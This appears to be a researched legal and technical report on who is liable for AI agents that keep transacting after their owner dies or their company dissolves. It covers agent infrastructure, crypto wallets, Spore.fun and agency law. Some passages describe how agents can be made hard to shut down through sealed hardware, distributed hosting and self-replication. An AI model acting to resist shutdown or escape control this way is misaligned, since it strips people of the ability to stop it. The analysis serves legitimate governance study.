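# Who answers for an AI agent after its owner has died or its organization has dissolved

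## AI agents, their principals, and what it means for a principal to end

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. People and companies use such agents to buy stock, answer customers, negotiate with suppliers and pay bills. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The principal's death or closure does not automatically stop the agent. An orphaned agent is one that is still running after its principal has died or dissolved, before anyone with legal authority has taken control of it. Its orders can look the same to a supplier as they did while the principal was alive or operating. Who answers for those orders is a matter of agency, probate, trust and company law. Courts and legislatures developed these areas of law around human intermediaries, who tend to learn when a client has died.

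### What a transacting agent does

Most current agents pair a large language model with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, calls this software the harness and describes how the two work in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, such as a purchase, and the outcome returns to the model as input for planning the next step.

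An AI agent can act without waiting for its user. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, checks its objectives at timed intervals and acts on them, often while the user is asleep, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). The user connects it to email, a calendar and other services, and can give it an instruction as short as a request to negotiate a vendor contract.

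In April 2026 the safety startup Andon Labs gave an agent built on Google's Gemini $21,000 and told it to run a café in Stockholm at a profit. As Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), the agent set up electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and the agent had spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves. A member of Andon's staff blamed the model's limited memory, because the agent had no record of an order once it dropped out of the text the model could still read. Each of those accounts and orders gives somebody obligations to a wholesaler or a utility. While Andon Labs is in business, a supplier with an unpaid invoice can contact the company.

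Instructions can be much looser than "run this café". In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses an example from the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Kolt asks which platforms the agent may use, how often it must seek the user's consent, whether it may delegate and who is liable if it does harm. If the user dies in the second month, the instruction still stands and the money is still there to spend, but the agent has nobody to consult.

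### AI agents and legal agents

"Agent" was a legal term before it was applied to AI. A legal agent is a person whom the law treats as authorized to act for another, such as a sales representative or an employee who signs for deliveries. In the United States, the standard statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under it, the relationship exists only if the principal agrees that the agent will act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) also starts from a consensual relationship between persons in which the principal has a right of control.

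Software does not agree to anything in that sense, as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*. A court also cannot fine or imprison it. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal tells a human agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight, and the agent spends $150. If the overspend falls outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. An AI agent that makes the same mistake has no money of its own, so even while the principal is alive, there is one fewer party who could cover the loss.

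Under the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but finds it weaker than it looks, because the drafters qualified it with the words "at present" and cited only one article in support, leaving out earlier scholarship on the other side. Some scholars would apply agency rules to software that exercises discretion, because those rules already cover human agents who depart from their instructions. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency law is least useful for the most autonomous systems. A principal does not answer for acts beyond the agent's authority, and the doctrine rests on the assumption that the agent can bear some responsibility itself, which software cannot.

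The disagreement matters more once the principal is dead. If the agent is only an instrument, a court has to decide who was using it after its user had died. If it resembles a legal agent, the court would start from the rules on when a principal's death ends an agent's authority. For now, the view that it is an instrument prevails. In discussions of AI agents, "principal" therefore means whoever the software acts for, and does not imply that agency law governs their relationship.

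### Estates, trusts, companies and DAOs

When a person dies, her property and debts become her estate. A personal representative manages the estate until the debts are settled and the rest has gone to those entitled to it. A representative named in the will is called an executor. If there is no will, or no executor able to serve, a court appoints an administrator. Either one usually needs a court document before a bank will cooperate, and getting it can take weeks or months.

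In a trust, one person holds property for the benefit of others or for a purpose such as a charity. The trustee has legal title to the property but must manage it for the beneficiaries or the purpose, not for herself. Bloomberg Government's commentary describes a trustee as a special class of agent. Both owe a duty of loyalty, but they differ in almost every other respect. Unlike an agent, whom a principal can instruct and dismiss, a trustee ordinarily does not take orders from the beneficiaries, and she makes contracts in her own name. An AI agent cannot be a trustee under current law because, as the same commentary notes, it holds no title to assets and nobody can sue it.

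Companies end differently because a company is a legal person separate from its owners, and can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Dissolution is the legal event that ends its normal business. Winding up is the work of collecting its assets, paying its debts and distributing what is left. In most US states dissolution comes first, and the company continues to exist for as long as it needs to wind up. In England winding up normally comes first, and the company ceases to exist when it is dissolved.

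A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that holds assets and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, often without a registered company. Members typically vote with digital tokens, and a program releases money from the shared treasury when a vote passes.

### Five ways for a principal to be gone

"The principal is gone" can describe quite different situations, and it matters which one an agent is in.

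The death of an individual owner is the clearest way for a principal to end. It has a date, a doctor certifies it, and the person can no longer be a party to anything. At first, however, no successor has the power to act. The family may know of the death within the hour and still have no authority over the owner's accounts.

When a sole trustee dies, the trust survives. Its beneficiaries remain, and so does its property, which was never hers to leave to her heirs. But the office of trustee is vacant, and the AI agent she set up to manage the trust's investments keeps trading. Her executor, busy with her own house and bank account, may not realize that she also held property in trust.

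Voluntary dissolution should be the easy case, because the owners decide to close the company and choose the date, and directors or a liquidator stay on to wind it up. If an agent keeps making purchases afterward, someone left it off the list of things to shut down.

In an administrative strike-off, usually called administrative dissolution in the United States, a government registrar removes a company from the register, most often because it has stopped filing its returns or paying its fees. Its directors may be alive, solvent and unaware of the removal, and they and the company's agent may keep trading for months. The principal has then formally ended, but the people who could switch off the agent are still at work. The company can often be restored to the register.

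A DAO whose members stop voting may never legally end. No one files a notice of dissolution, and no registrar records one. The tokens still exist, the treasury still holds money, and an agent with standing permission to spend that money can keep spending it. People could dispute when the organization ended, or whether it has ended at all.

Certifying a death does not automatically notify the online services an agent depends on. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026) found no defined protocol for telling a service provider that an account holder has died. The paper covers accounts in general and barely discusses AI agents that transact, but agents work through accounts. It adds that most online systems do not distinguish between a person and their credentials. One of its examples is a dead US congressman's social media account, which promoted a candidate for his seat.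 Similarly, a supplier who receives an order through a dead customer's login sees it as coming from the customer.

### Four questions that sound like one

Asking who is "responsible" for an agent whose principal has died or dissolved combines four questions: who is bound by the contracts it makes, who pays for the harm it does to people, who owns it, and who can stop it.

Even without software, different parties can answer for different things. When a shop makes deliveries in a leased van, the customer's contract is with the shop. A pedestrian hit by the van has no contract with anyone, but may claim against the driver and the driver's employer. The leasing company owns the van, and whoever has the keys can stop it. Few people find this confusing, because everyone involved is alive and can say what they are responsible for.

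The distinction is hard to see while a sole trader with an AI agent is alive, because she fills nearly every role. She owes the supplier, faces the injured customer's claim, owns the accounts and knows the password. Her death separates those roles. The supplier wants to be paid, which depends on whether a contract exists and with whom. That contract is irrelevant to the injured customer, who needs a defendant able to pay. An heir may have a good claim to the agent but no way to log in. The hosting company could quickly cut the agent off, but it has no claim to it and perhaps no duty to anybody.

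Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold. The scaffold is extra software that gives the model access to tools and services. Different firms can own or host each of these parts, and the user may have only some instructions, a few accounts and the money in them.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that kept acting after its owner died. This is less certain for the agents of dead trustees, dissolved companies and lapsed DAOs, but there is little reason to expect many cases there either. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents at all.

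That remark comes from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet assistant shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, but the appeals court vacated it, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges read the statute as applying to whoever accesses a computer, and held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The users, not Perplexity, were therefore accessing Amazon, through their own computers. On September 10 the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

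The court was only predicting whether Amazon would probably win on the merits, and it expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that a provider that does enough to help its users' agents might, at some undefined point, become the relevant actor itself.

The reasoning is also hard to apply to an orphaned agent, because it attributes the act to the user who gave the instructions rather than to the company that supplied the tool, and an orphaned agent no longer has that user. If the user has died, a court could look back to the last instruction she gave, or it could reconsider the role of the provider that kept the service running. The judges in Amazon's case did not have to choose between these options.

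### A trader, her agent and six dates

In this invented example, a sole trader, meaning a person in business under her own name with no company, uses an AI agent to resell goods online. The agent can use a payment card and a digital wallet holding $40,000. Her whole estate, including the wallet, comes to $50,000.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The trader dies. The agent keeps running. |
| March 5 | The agent orders $12,000 of stock from a supplier who does not know of the death. |
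| April 10 | The agent sells a faulty item that causes $90,000 of injury. |
| April 20 | A court appoints a personal representative. |
| May 15 | The personal representative finds the agent. |
| June 1 | The personal representative stops it. |

The agent runs for 92 days after the death. For the first 50 days there is no personal representative, and both the order and the sale take place during this period. For the next 25 days a representative is in office but does not know that the agent exists. For the last 17 days he knows about it but has not yet stopped it. The order and the injury together come to $102,000, a little over twice the value of the estate.

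Two variants change the principal but keep the same amounts. In the first, the trader runs the business as sole trustee of a trust, so the goods and the $40,000 are trust property, and she dies on March 1. In the second, a company owns the business and dissolves on March 1. In both, the agent places the same order with the same unsuspecting supplier on March 5 and sells the same faulty item on April 10.

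## Why an agent keeps transacting after its owner is gone

In the invented example, the trader's agent runs for 92 days after she dies. To keep running, an agent needs only a computer, a model to call, credentials for the services it uses, money, and something that starts each round of work. The owner arranges all five, but none requires her to be alive afterward.

### What a running agent needs

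The trigger is the least likely of these to fail. A timer like OpenClaw's goes off whether or not anyone reads the results. Other agents start work when an order or an email arrives, and customers who haven't heard that the owner died keep sending them. An agent stops on the day its owner dies only if it waits for the owner to type a request or approve a purchase.

If the agent runs on the owner's computer, it may keep running until someone clearing the house unplugs the computer. If it runs on a rented server, the hosting company has no reason to check on it until a payment fails. The company then typically emails the owner reminders that nobody reads, and suspends the server some weeks later.

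Access to the model usually comes from another company, which charges by use. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that this company can halt an agent at once by banning the account or withdrawing the service. Providers also retire models, generally with months of notice. A living owner would change one setting to move the agent to a newer model. If nobody does, the agent fails on the retirement date unless its software makes the switch automatically.

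Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other services. Some expire within an hour, but software can renew them without a person, and others work until somebody revokes them. The agent tends to run into trouble when a service requires proof that a human is there, for instance by texting a code to a phone whose contract has lapsed.

For a consumer agent on a hosted account with a payment card, payment is probably the first thing to fail. The bank is one of the first places a family calls, and it blocks the account once it knows of the death. The host and the model provider then go unpaid. Suppose the family calls the bank after two weeks and the host allows another month without payment. If the trader's agent had only her card to pay with, it would stop around April 14, four days after it sold the faulty item, and the family might never have known the agent existed.

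An agent can keep transacting after its owner dies because it works from day to day through the owner's account, which can stay open for years after the death. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that every action today's agents take depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. That is a fair description of how people set agents up, but the holder doesn't have to be alive for the agent to keep using the account.

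### Payments that outlast the payer

Ordinary automatic payments provide the best evidence of how long an agent could keep transacting after its owner dies. In October 2025, firefighters responding to a leak in a flat in Valencia, Spain, found the remains of a man who had died about 15 years earlier. His pension had kept arriving and automatically covered his utility bills and community fees, according to Murcia Today. Neighbors assumed he had moved to a care home. The Olive Press (2025) reported that local authorities took no action because the payments continued.

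Accounts differ on how well this worked. The Latvian news site BB.LV reported €11,000 in unpaid utility bills, which the pension only partly covered (*Dead Pensioner Lived in Apartment in EU Country for 15 Years*, 2025). In both accounts, someone came to the door only because a gutter was blocked.

The arrangement lasted because nobody had told the pension payer to stop sending money. The US Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General (2015) described a case with larger sums, in which two California public pension funds paid $114,492 and $203,178 after a retired woman had died. Her son was taking the money, so the case involved fraud and is weak evidence about deaths that simply go unnoticed. It does suggest that payers rely heavily on relatives to report a death.

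Unlike a standing payment, an agent can start new transactions. For 15 years the same few payments left the dead man's account, none of them to a new supplier. An agent with access to that account could have run it down in a week. It could also have ordered stock, booked couriers and subscribed to new services, each of which would have added a creditor who had never dealt with the man while he was alive.

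### Company agents and forgotten credentials

A company's agent usually works through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than an employee. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that one agent may hold credentials for the customer database, email, cloud servers and payment systems. When an employee leaves, someone normally closes that person's accounts from a checklist, but the checklist tends to omit service accounts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), companies give these accounts standing permissions, bury them in code and never review them.

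If the employee who set up a purchasing agent dies or resigns, the agent will carry on as before. Its principal is the company, which still exists and pays the bills, so the agent is not orphaned in this report's sense. It may be orphaned in practice if nobody else at the company knows about it.

An agent is less likely to keep running after a company dissolves than after an owner dies, at least when someone is winding the company up. A liquidator collects the bank balances and cancels the contracts she can find. Anything she misses is probably something with no monthly bill, such as a server the company prepaid for a year or an agent running inside a customer's systems. A struck-off company may have no liquidator. Its card and cloud account keep working until the bank or a supplier checks the register.

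Companies often keep loose track of agents and the credentials they use. *AI Identity* (2026) cites an analysis of 27 million "non-human identities" in companies (the accounts, keys and tokens that programs use), which found 144 of them for every human identity. The same paper reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A shared key is awkward to revoke because doing so cuts off every other program that uses it, and the logs may not show which program placed an order.

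These figures need some caution. *AI Identity* takes them from other people's surveys, and much of the counting in this field comes from firms that sell tools for managing credentials and benefit from large numbers. The figures also count a key for a nightly backup the same as one for an agent with a payment card, and most of those 144 identities are probably more like the backup key. They don't measure ownerless agents, and nobody seems to have published how many agents are still running after the person or company behind them has gone.

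A company would need records to produce that number, and few seem to keep them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's identity as something to manage over its whole life, and recommends recording which person or process authorized the agent and for how long. An expiring credential would go further by stopping the agent unless someone renewed the credential.

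### Agents with their own wallets

Whoever holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and there is no bank for the family to call. A blockchain checks signatures but doesn't record the owner's death, so a program can go on producing valid signatures after its owner has died. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) says that an agent living on a blockchain "can only go bankrupt". The agent freezes when its wallet cannot cover the next transaction, and it starts again if anyone tops the wallet up, even decades later. The paper is a work of speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but existing blockchains already allow this.

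In the simplest arrangement, the owner keeps a copy of the key, and her heirs can take over the wallet if they find it. Some developers have deliberately given up that option by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The agent creates and keeps its keys inside. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an experiment called tee_hee_he, in which an agent's wallet and X credentials were confined to Intel hardware of this kind until a timed release, so no developer could act as the agent during the run. With a timed release, somebody can at least regain control on a set date.

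In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the systems under an agent resist attempts to intervene or shut them down. They consider six layers, from undersea cables up to the agent itself, and ask who could stop it at each one. An agent on an ordinary cloud server ranks low, however clever it is, because the cloud provider can switch it off. The same agent ranks high if its keys are in sealed hardware, it runs on machines rented from many independent operators, and its money is on a major blockchain. Most real cases are mixed. For example, Truth Terminal, a chatbot that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, relied on an X account to reach its audience, and X could suspend that account.

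*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to keep running when someone wants it stopped. A wallet alone provides neither, since an operator can still shut down the model or the server.

People who build these agents mostly agree that today's agents depend on services outside the blockchain. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying agents and analyzed ten public recordings, eight from an industry summit. A developer at a gaming studio said that an agent whose logic sits entirely on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network. He added that most of today's agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". A manager at a finance company noted that the models do not run on the blockchain and that the agents deal with people on centralized platforms.

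One developer said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start up somewhere else. Another developer's team had not issued the coin associated with its agent, but considered itself legally responsible for whatever the agent did because it kept the agent running. If that team disappeared, the agent might keep running without the people who feel responsible for it.

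The sample is small, and some of the thirteen people in it recommended each other. But they have a professional interest in agents that nobody can shut down, so their statement that most agents can be shut down is more credible.

### What happened on Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the closest thing to a field test of agents that fund themselves. A team at Phala Network, which provides computing in sealed hardware, launched it on December 25, 2024. Each agent issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on attention, and promotes it on X. The proceeds go into a treasury that pays for the agent's computing. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with small random changes to their settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent is supposed to transfer its remaining money to a common fund and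 shut down.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the project from January to April 2025, drawing on 17,214 posts by the original agent, transactions on the Solana blockchain and hour-long interviews with two of the core developers. The coins, the payments for computing and the reproduction all worked as designed. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

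Trading bots known as snipers caused part of the trouble. They watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought each new coin as soon as it appeared, which drove ordinary buyers away. One early generation of agents died out this way, and the developers changed the launch procedure twice to protect later ones. The agents also depended on X, which limits daily posts, requires a verified phone number for developer access and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic.

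It is less clear whether the developers could have stopped an agent. *Spore in the Wild* mentions a kill switch that let them end any agent at will. In *Trustless Autonomy*, a developer describes a narrower rule that automatically stops an agent after its coin has fallen for two weeks. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong write that not even the original developers can terminate an agent once it is running. The setup may have changed between the papers, or this last claim may cover only what happens inside the sealed hardware, while the company that runs the servers can still turn them off. The two earlier accounts deserve more weight because they draw directly on interviews with people who built the system.

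Spore.fun is weak evidence of how agents fare after their owners die. No owner died, and the developers were on hand to fix things. The agents' income came from speculation in their own coins, an unusual business that may not resemble reselling goods or answering customers. After less than five months, one of the 14 agents survived, which suggests that agents left to support themselves mostly run out of money or attention. Hu and Fangting cite the project as proof that self-supporting agents are no longer hypothetical. It supports that claim, but it doesn't show that agents can persist for years with nobody looking after them.

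### How long $40,000 would last

An agent with savings can keep running before its income covers its costs. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for an agent never to run out of money, its expected revenue must at least equal its costs, which include model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Until then, the number of months it can run is its savings divided by the amount by which its monthly costs exceed its monthly income.

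How long the trader's $40,000 wallet would last depends almost entirely on the assumed costs. Qu and colleagues cite a figure of about $1 an hour, or $730 a month, from MiniMax, which sells the model and has an interest in making it look cheap. The other rates below are assumptions, except for the last, which comes from the Stockholm café. In at most six and a half weeks, the café's agent spent at least $10,300 more than it took in.

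| Assumption | Net cost per month | $40,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 an hour, no income | $730 | about 4 years 7 months |
| $1 an hour, $400 a month of income | $330 | about 10 years |
| $10 an hour, no income | $7,300 | about 5½ months |
| Losing money as fast as the café | at least $6,900 | under 6 months |

An agent that does very little can run for a long time, but once an agent buys things, its purchases use up far more money than its computing bill. Three orders the size of the trader's $12,000 stock purchase would leave $4,000 in the wallet, and if the goods did not sell, the agent would be close to running out of money. Even a full wallet would not help if the host accepts only cards, although Qu and colleagues list model and cloud services that take cryptocurrency.

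There is little evidence on whether such an agent could break even. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, by its creator's account. Running it for a week at $1 an hour would cost $168, leaving about $32 for servers, tools and mistakes. They also cite an October 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which agents completed 2.5% of the jobs to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current agent could probably earn more than that figure suggests. But an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it, and Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures both revenue and costs.

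Their larger prediction is an agent that pays its own bills and copies itself to new servers faster than anyone can take the copies down. They call this a near-term possibility and acknowledge that no fully self-sufficient agent exists yet. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of blockchain agents, lists self-funding agents among the categories with the fewest entries. The newsletter Hyperdimensional predicts that such agents will arrive sooner or later, but notes that the rogue agents in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face did not try to copy themselves or buy replacement computing power.

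The trader's agent can do damage without any of that. Running it for 92 days at $1 an hour costs $2,208. Even if it also pays the supplier in full and sells nothing, its wallet holds $25,792 on June 1, when the personal representative stops the agent.

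## How death ends authority, and who is bound by a later contract

Suppose that on March 5, four days after the trader's death, her AI agent orders $12,000 of stock from a supplier who doesn't know she has died. The supplier ships the goods on credit and sends an invoice. The estate has to pay only if a rule binds it to an order placed after her death. Which rules apply depends on whether a court treats the software as her instrument or as a legal agent.

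### Instrument or legal agent

American legal authorities mostly treat the software as an instrument. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott compares a program that makes transactions to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, none of which can hold rights or owe obligations. Her reading carries some weight because, as reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, she was responsible for drafting it. Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position in a textbook, even for a program that works as an intermediary.

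Under this view, a living owner is liable in some cases where agency law could excuse her. An employer can avoid liability for what an employee does while pursuing his own business, which courts call a frolic. DeMott allows no such exception for a program that malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

Others would treat capable programs as legal agents. An article in *Communications of the ACM* argues that this would protect both the people who use the programs and the people who deal with them, because a large body of settled law would then apply. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* uses agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, but rejects applying it directly to software.

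In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he traveled. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal reasoned, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. His claim was for negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada was also still in business and able to pay.

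### What the electronic-contract statutes cover

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to records without review by an individual. The official comment calls it a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day allow such programs "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition differently if that happened.

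Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. According to the comment on that section, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was her act, and the acts of her electronic agent count as hers. One example in the comment on section 9 is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when it receives certain inventory data, which is close to what the trader's agent does.

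None of these provisions mentions death. The supplier could argue that the trader programmed the agent, so its order was her act. Her estate could reply that the intention has to come from use as well as programming, and that she was not using the agent on March 5. Section 9 also makes a record's effect depend on the circumstances when it was created, and she had already died by then. The supplier could also argue that the estate was the user, since an estate is a person under the statute. But an estate acts through a personal representative, and hers had none until April 20.

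Even if the supplier wins that argument, it still needs a contract, and the statute does not change contract law. An order is normally an offer to buy. Under section 48 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an offer lapses when the person who made it dies, even if the other side does not know. The official comment describes this rule as a relic of the view that a contract requires a meeting of minds, so a court might be reluctant to extend it. But if death cancels an offer that a person made while alive, a machine probably could not make a valid new one for her four days later. The supplier would have a stronger case if she had signed a supply contract in January and the March order merely carried it out.

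The United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a newer template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. The trader deployed the agent, nobody controlled it on March 5, and her estate benefits if the goods arrive, so the order is probably hers. But the guide treats attribution as a preliminary step and leaves its legal consequences to national law, which presumably also governs the effect of her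 death.

Article 8, which is optional, would let the estate disown an action that the trader could not reasonably have expected, but only if the supplier knew or should have known that she did not expect it. She would have expected an ordinary stock order, so the estate could not use the article to disown one.

Suppliers could avoid much of this uncertainty by adding a clause to their terms stating that every order from a customer's login binds the customer or her estate until the supplier receives notice of her death. The European Law Institute is already preparing standard terms for automated trading between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that still needs the institute's approval.

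### How death ends a legal agent's authority

A court that finds no answer in these statutes may borrow from agency law, which has dealt with the deaths of principals for two centuries. Agency law would apply directly if the trader had employed a person to place her orders.

Actual authority is an agent's power to bind a principal, based on what the principal told or showed the agent. At common law, the principal's death ended it immediately. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1823), a borrower had given his lender a power to sell the borrower's interest in two ships if he did not repay. He died still owing most of the money, and the Court held that the power ended when he died. It made an exception for a power "coupled with an interest", meaning the holder already had an interest in the property itself. Software cannot own property, so an AI agent could never rely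 on this exception.

The rule applied even when nobody could have known of the death. In the English case *Blades v. Free* (1829), a man went abroad and left at home a woman who had lived with him as his wife. He died abroad, and a tradesman supplied her with goods before the news arrived. The court held that the man's executor did not have to pay. New York's highest court reached a similar result in *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), writing that "there can be no agent where there is no principal." The defendant in that case had also dealt with the agent without notice of the death.

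The trader's case most closely resembles *Rigs v. Cage*, which the Tennessee Supreme Court decided in 1841. William Cage's agent, unaware that Cage had died, bought goods for him in Philadelphia. The goods went to Cage's surviving partner and never reached the administrator of Cage's estate. The court started from the rule that death revokes an agent's authority instantly and absolutely. By that rule, the trader's estate owes nothing under the March 5 order.

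Some judges found this rule too hard on people who had dealt with an agent in good faith. In *Ish v. Crane* (1862), a majority of the Ohio Supreme Court upheld a sale that an agent made after the principal's death, which neither side knew about. Judge Gholson dissented, complaining that the majority had given up an old principle to avoid hardship in one case. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* lists other American decisions that held estates to payments, deliveries and purchases of goods made in similar circumstances.

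Page adds that some of these cases, including *Ish v. Crane*, rest instead on the conduct of the administrator or heirs, who had accepted the benefit of the deal, knowing the facts, and could not then deny the agent's authority. Likewise, if the trader's personal representative finds the $12,000 of stock in May and sells it, he will struggle to refuse the invoice.

Under the American Law Institute's second Restatement, death ended an agent's authority even if the agent had no notice of it. The Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) changed that rule. Under section 3.07, the termination takes effect only when the agent has notice of the death. It also takes effect against an outsider who has notice. If a human assistant had placed the March 5 order without knowing of the death, he would still have had actual authority, and the estate would owe $12,000. The change is in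 some tension with section 3.04, which requires a principal to have legal capacity when the agent acts.

Courts can keep to the older rule because a Restatement is not legislation. *In re Capuzzi Estate*, a modern Michigan decision, still calls it "well-settled" that a principal's death revokes her agent's authority.

### Whose notice counts

Under the Restatement, a person has notice of a fact if she knows it, has reason to know it, has received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfill a duty to someone else. Every part of that definition concerns a person. To decide whether an AI agent had notice, a court could look at the model's data, or at what its operator or supplier knew.

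Suppose the trader's sister emails the business on March 3 to report the death, and the agent processes all incoming mail. Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic record is received once it enters the system that its recipient uses for such records, even if no individual is aware of it. But the recipient here is the dead trader, and the agent is not a person and cannot receive notice for itself.

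Treating the email as notice to the agent would also make the estate's liability depend on how the software happened to handle the message. The agent might filter it as spam, or read it and have no trace of it two days later, much as the Stockholm café's agent lost track of its own orders. An agent without email access would keep its authority longest, even though lack of access is a poor reason to bind an estate.

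The operator's knowledge works better as a test when an employee or contractor runs the agent, but the trader ran hers herself. Until the personal representative found the agent on May 15, nobody responsible for it knew both that it existed and that she was dead. On this reading of section 3.07, the agent's authority would have lasted 75 days, and if nobody had ever found it, its authority would have lasted as long as it ran. The UNCITRAL Model Law leaves the question of a user's state of mind to judges. Its drafters considered a rule that would have let a court infer what a user knew or intended from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but they left it out.

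A test based on the supplier's knowledge is the easiest of the three to apply, because a supplier has staff and an inbox, and courts often have to decide what a business knew. The Montana Legislature has adopted this kind of test, under which a principal's death ends the agency "as to every person having notice" of the termination. The test also fits the reason for requiring notice, which is to protect outsiders who could not have known. If the sister had written to the supplier on March 3, the supplier would probably have no claim for an order it accepted on March 5, even if its own software had accepted the order automatically.

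### Appearances and good faith

Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind the principal when her conduct has led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, it can outlast actual authority and ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief. So even if the agent's actual authority ended on March 1, the supplier might still rely on apparent authority on March 5.

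The appearance has to come from the trader, however, not from her agent. DeMott discusses a case in which CSX Transportation sold scrap railcars to a man whose check for $115,757 bounced. He had written from an email address at Recovery Express, and CSX sued that company. A federal court held that the address alone did not make it reasonable to believe he could buy railcars for the company.

An order from the trader's login is similar evidence. If the supplier had filled a dozen orders from her agent and she had paid for each, she had given the supplier good reason to trust the next one. If the agent found the supplier by itself and first made contact on March 5, she had never led the supplier to believe the agent had authority. It is also unsettled whether software can have apparent authority at all. Frankfurt Kurnit considers it an open question when an agent can bind even a living consumer.

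Statutes on powers of attorney protect outsiders more directly. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, gives another authority to act for her. Under section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), if someone acts in good faith under the document without actual knowledge that the principal has died, the act binds her successors. Arizona has enacted a similar rule. Instructions to software are not a power of attorney, because the software is not a person. But if the trader had given her bookkeeper a power of attorney, and he had used the AI agent to place the order without knowing she had died, the supplier's claim would probably survive.

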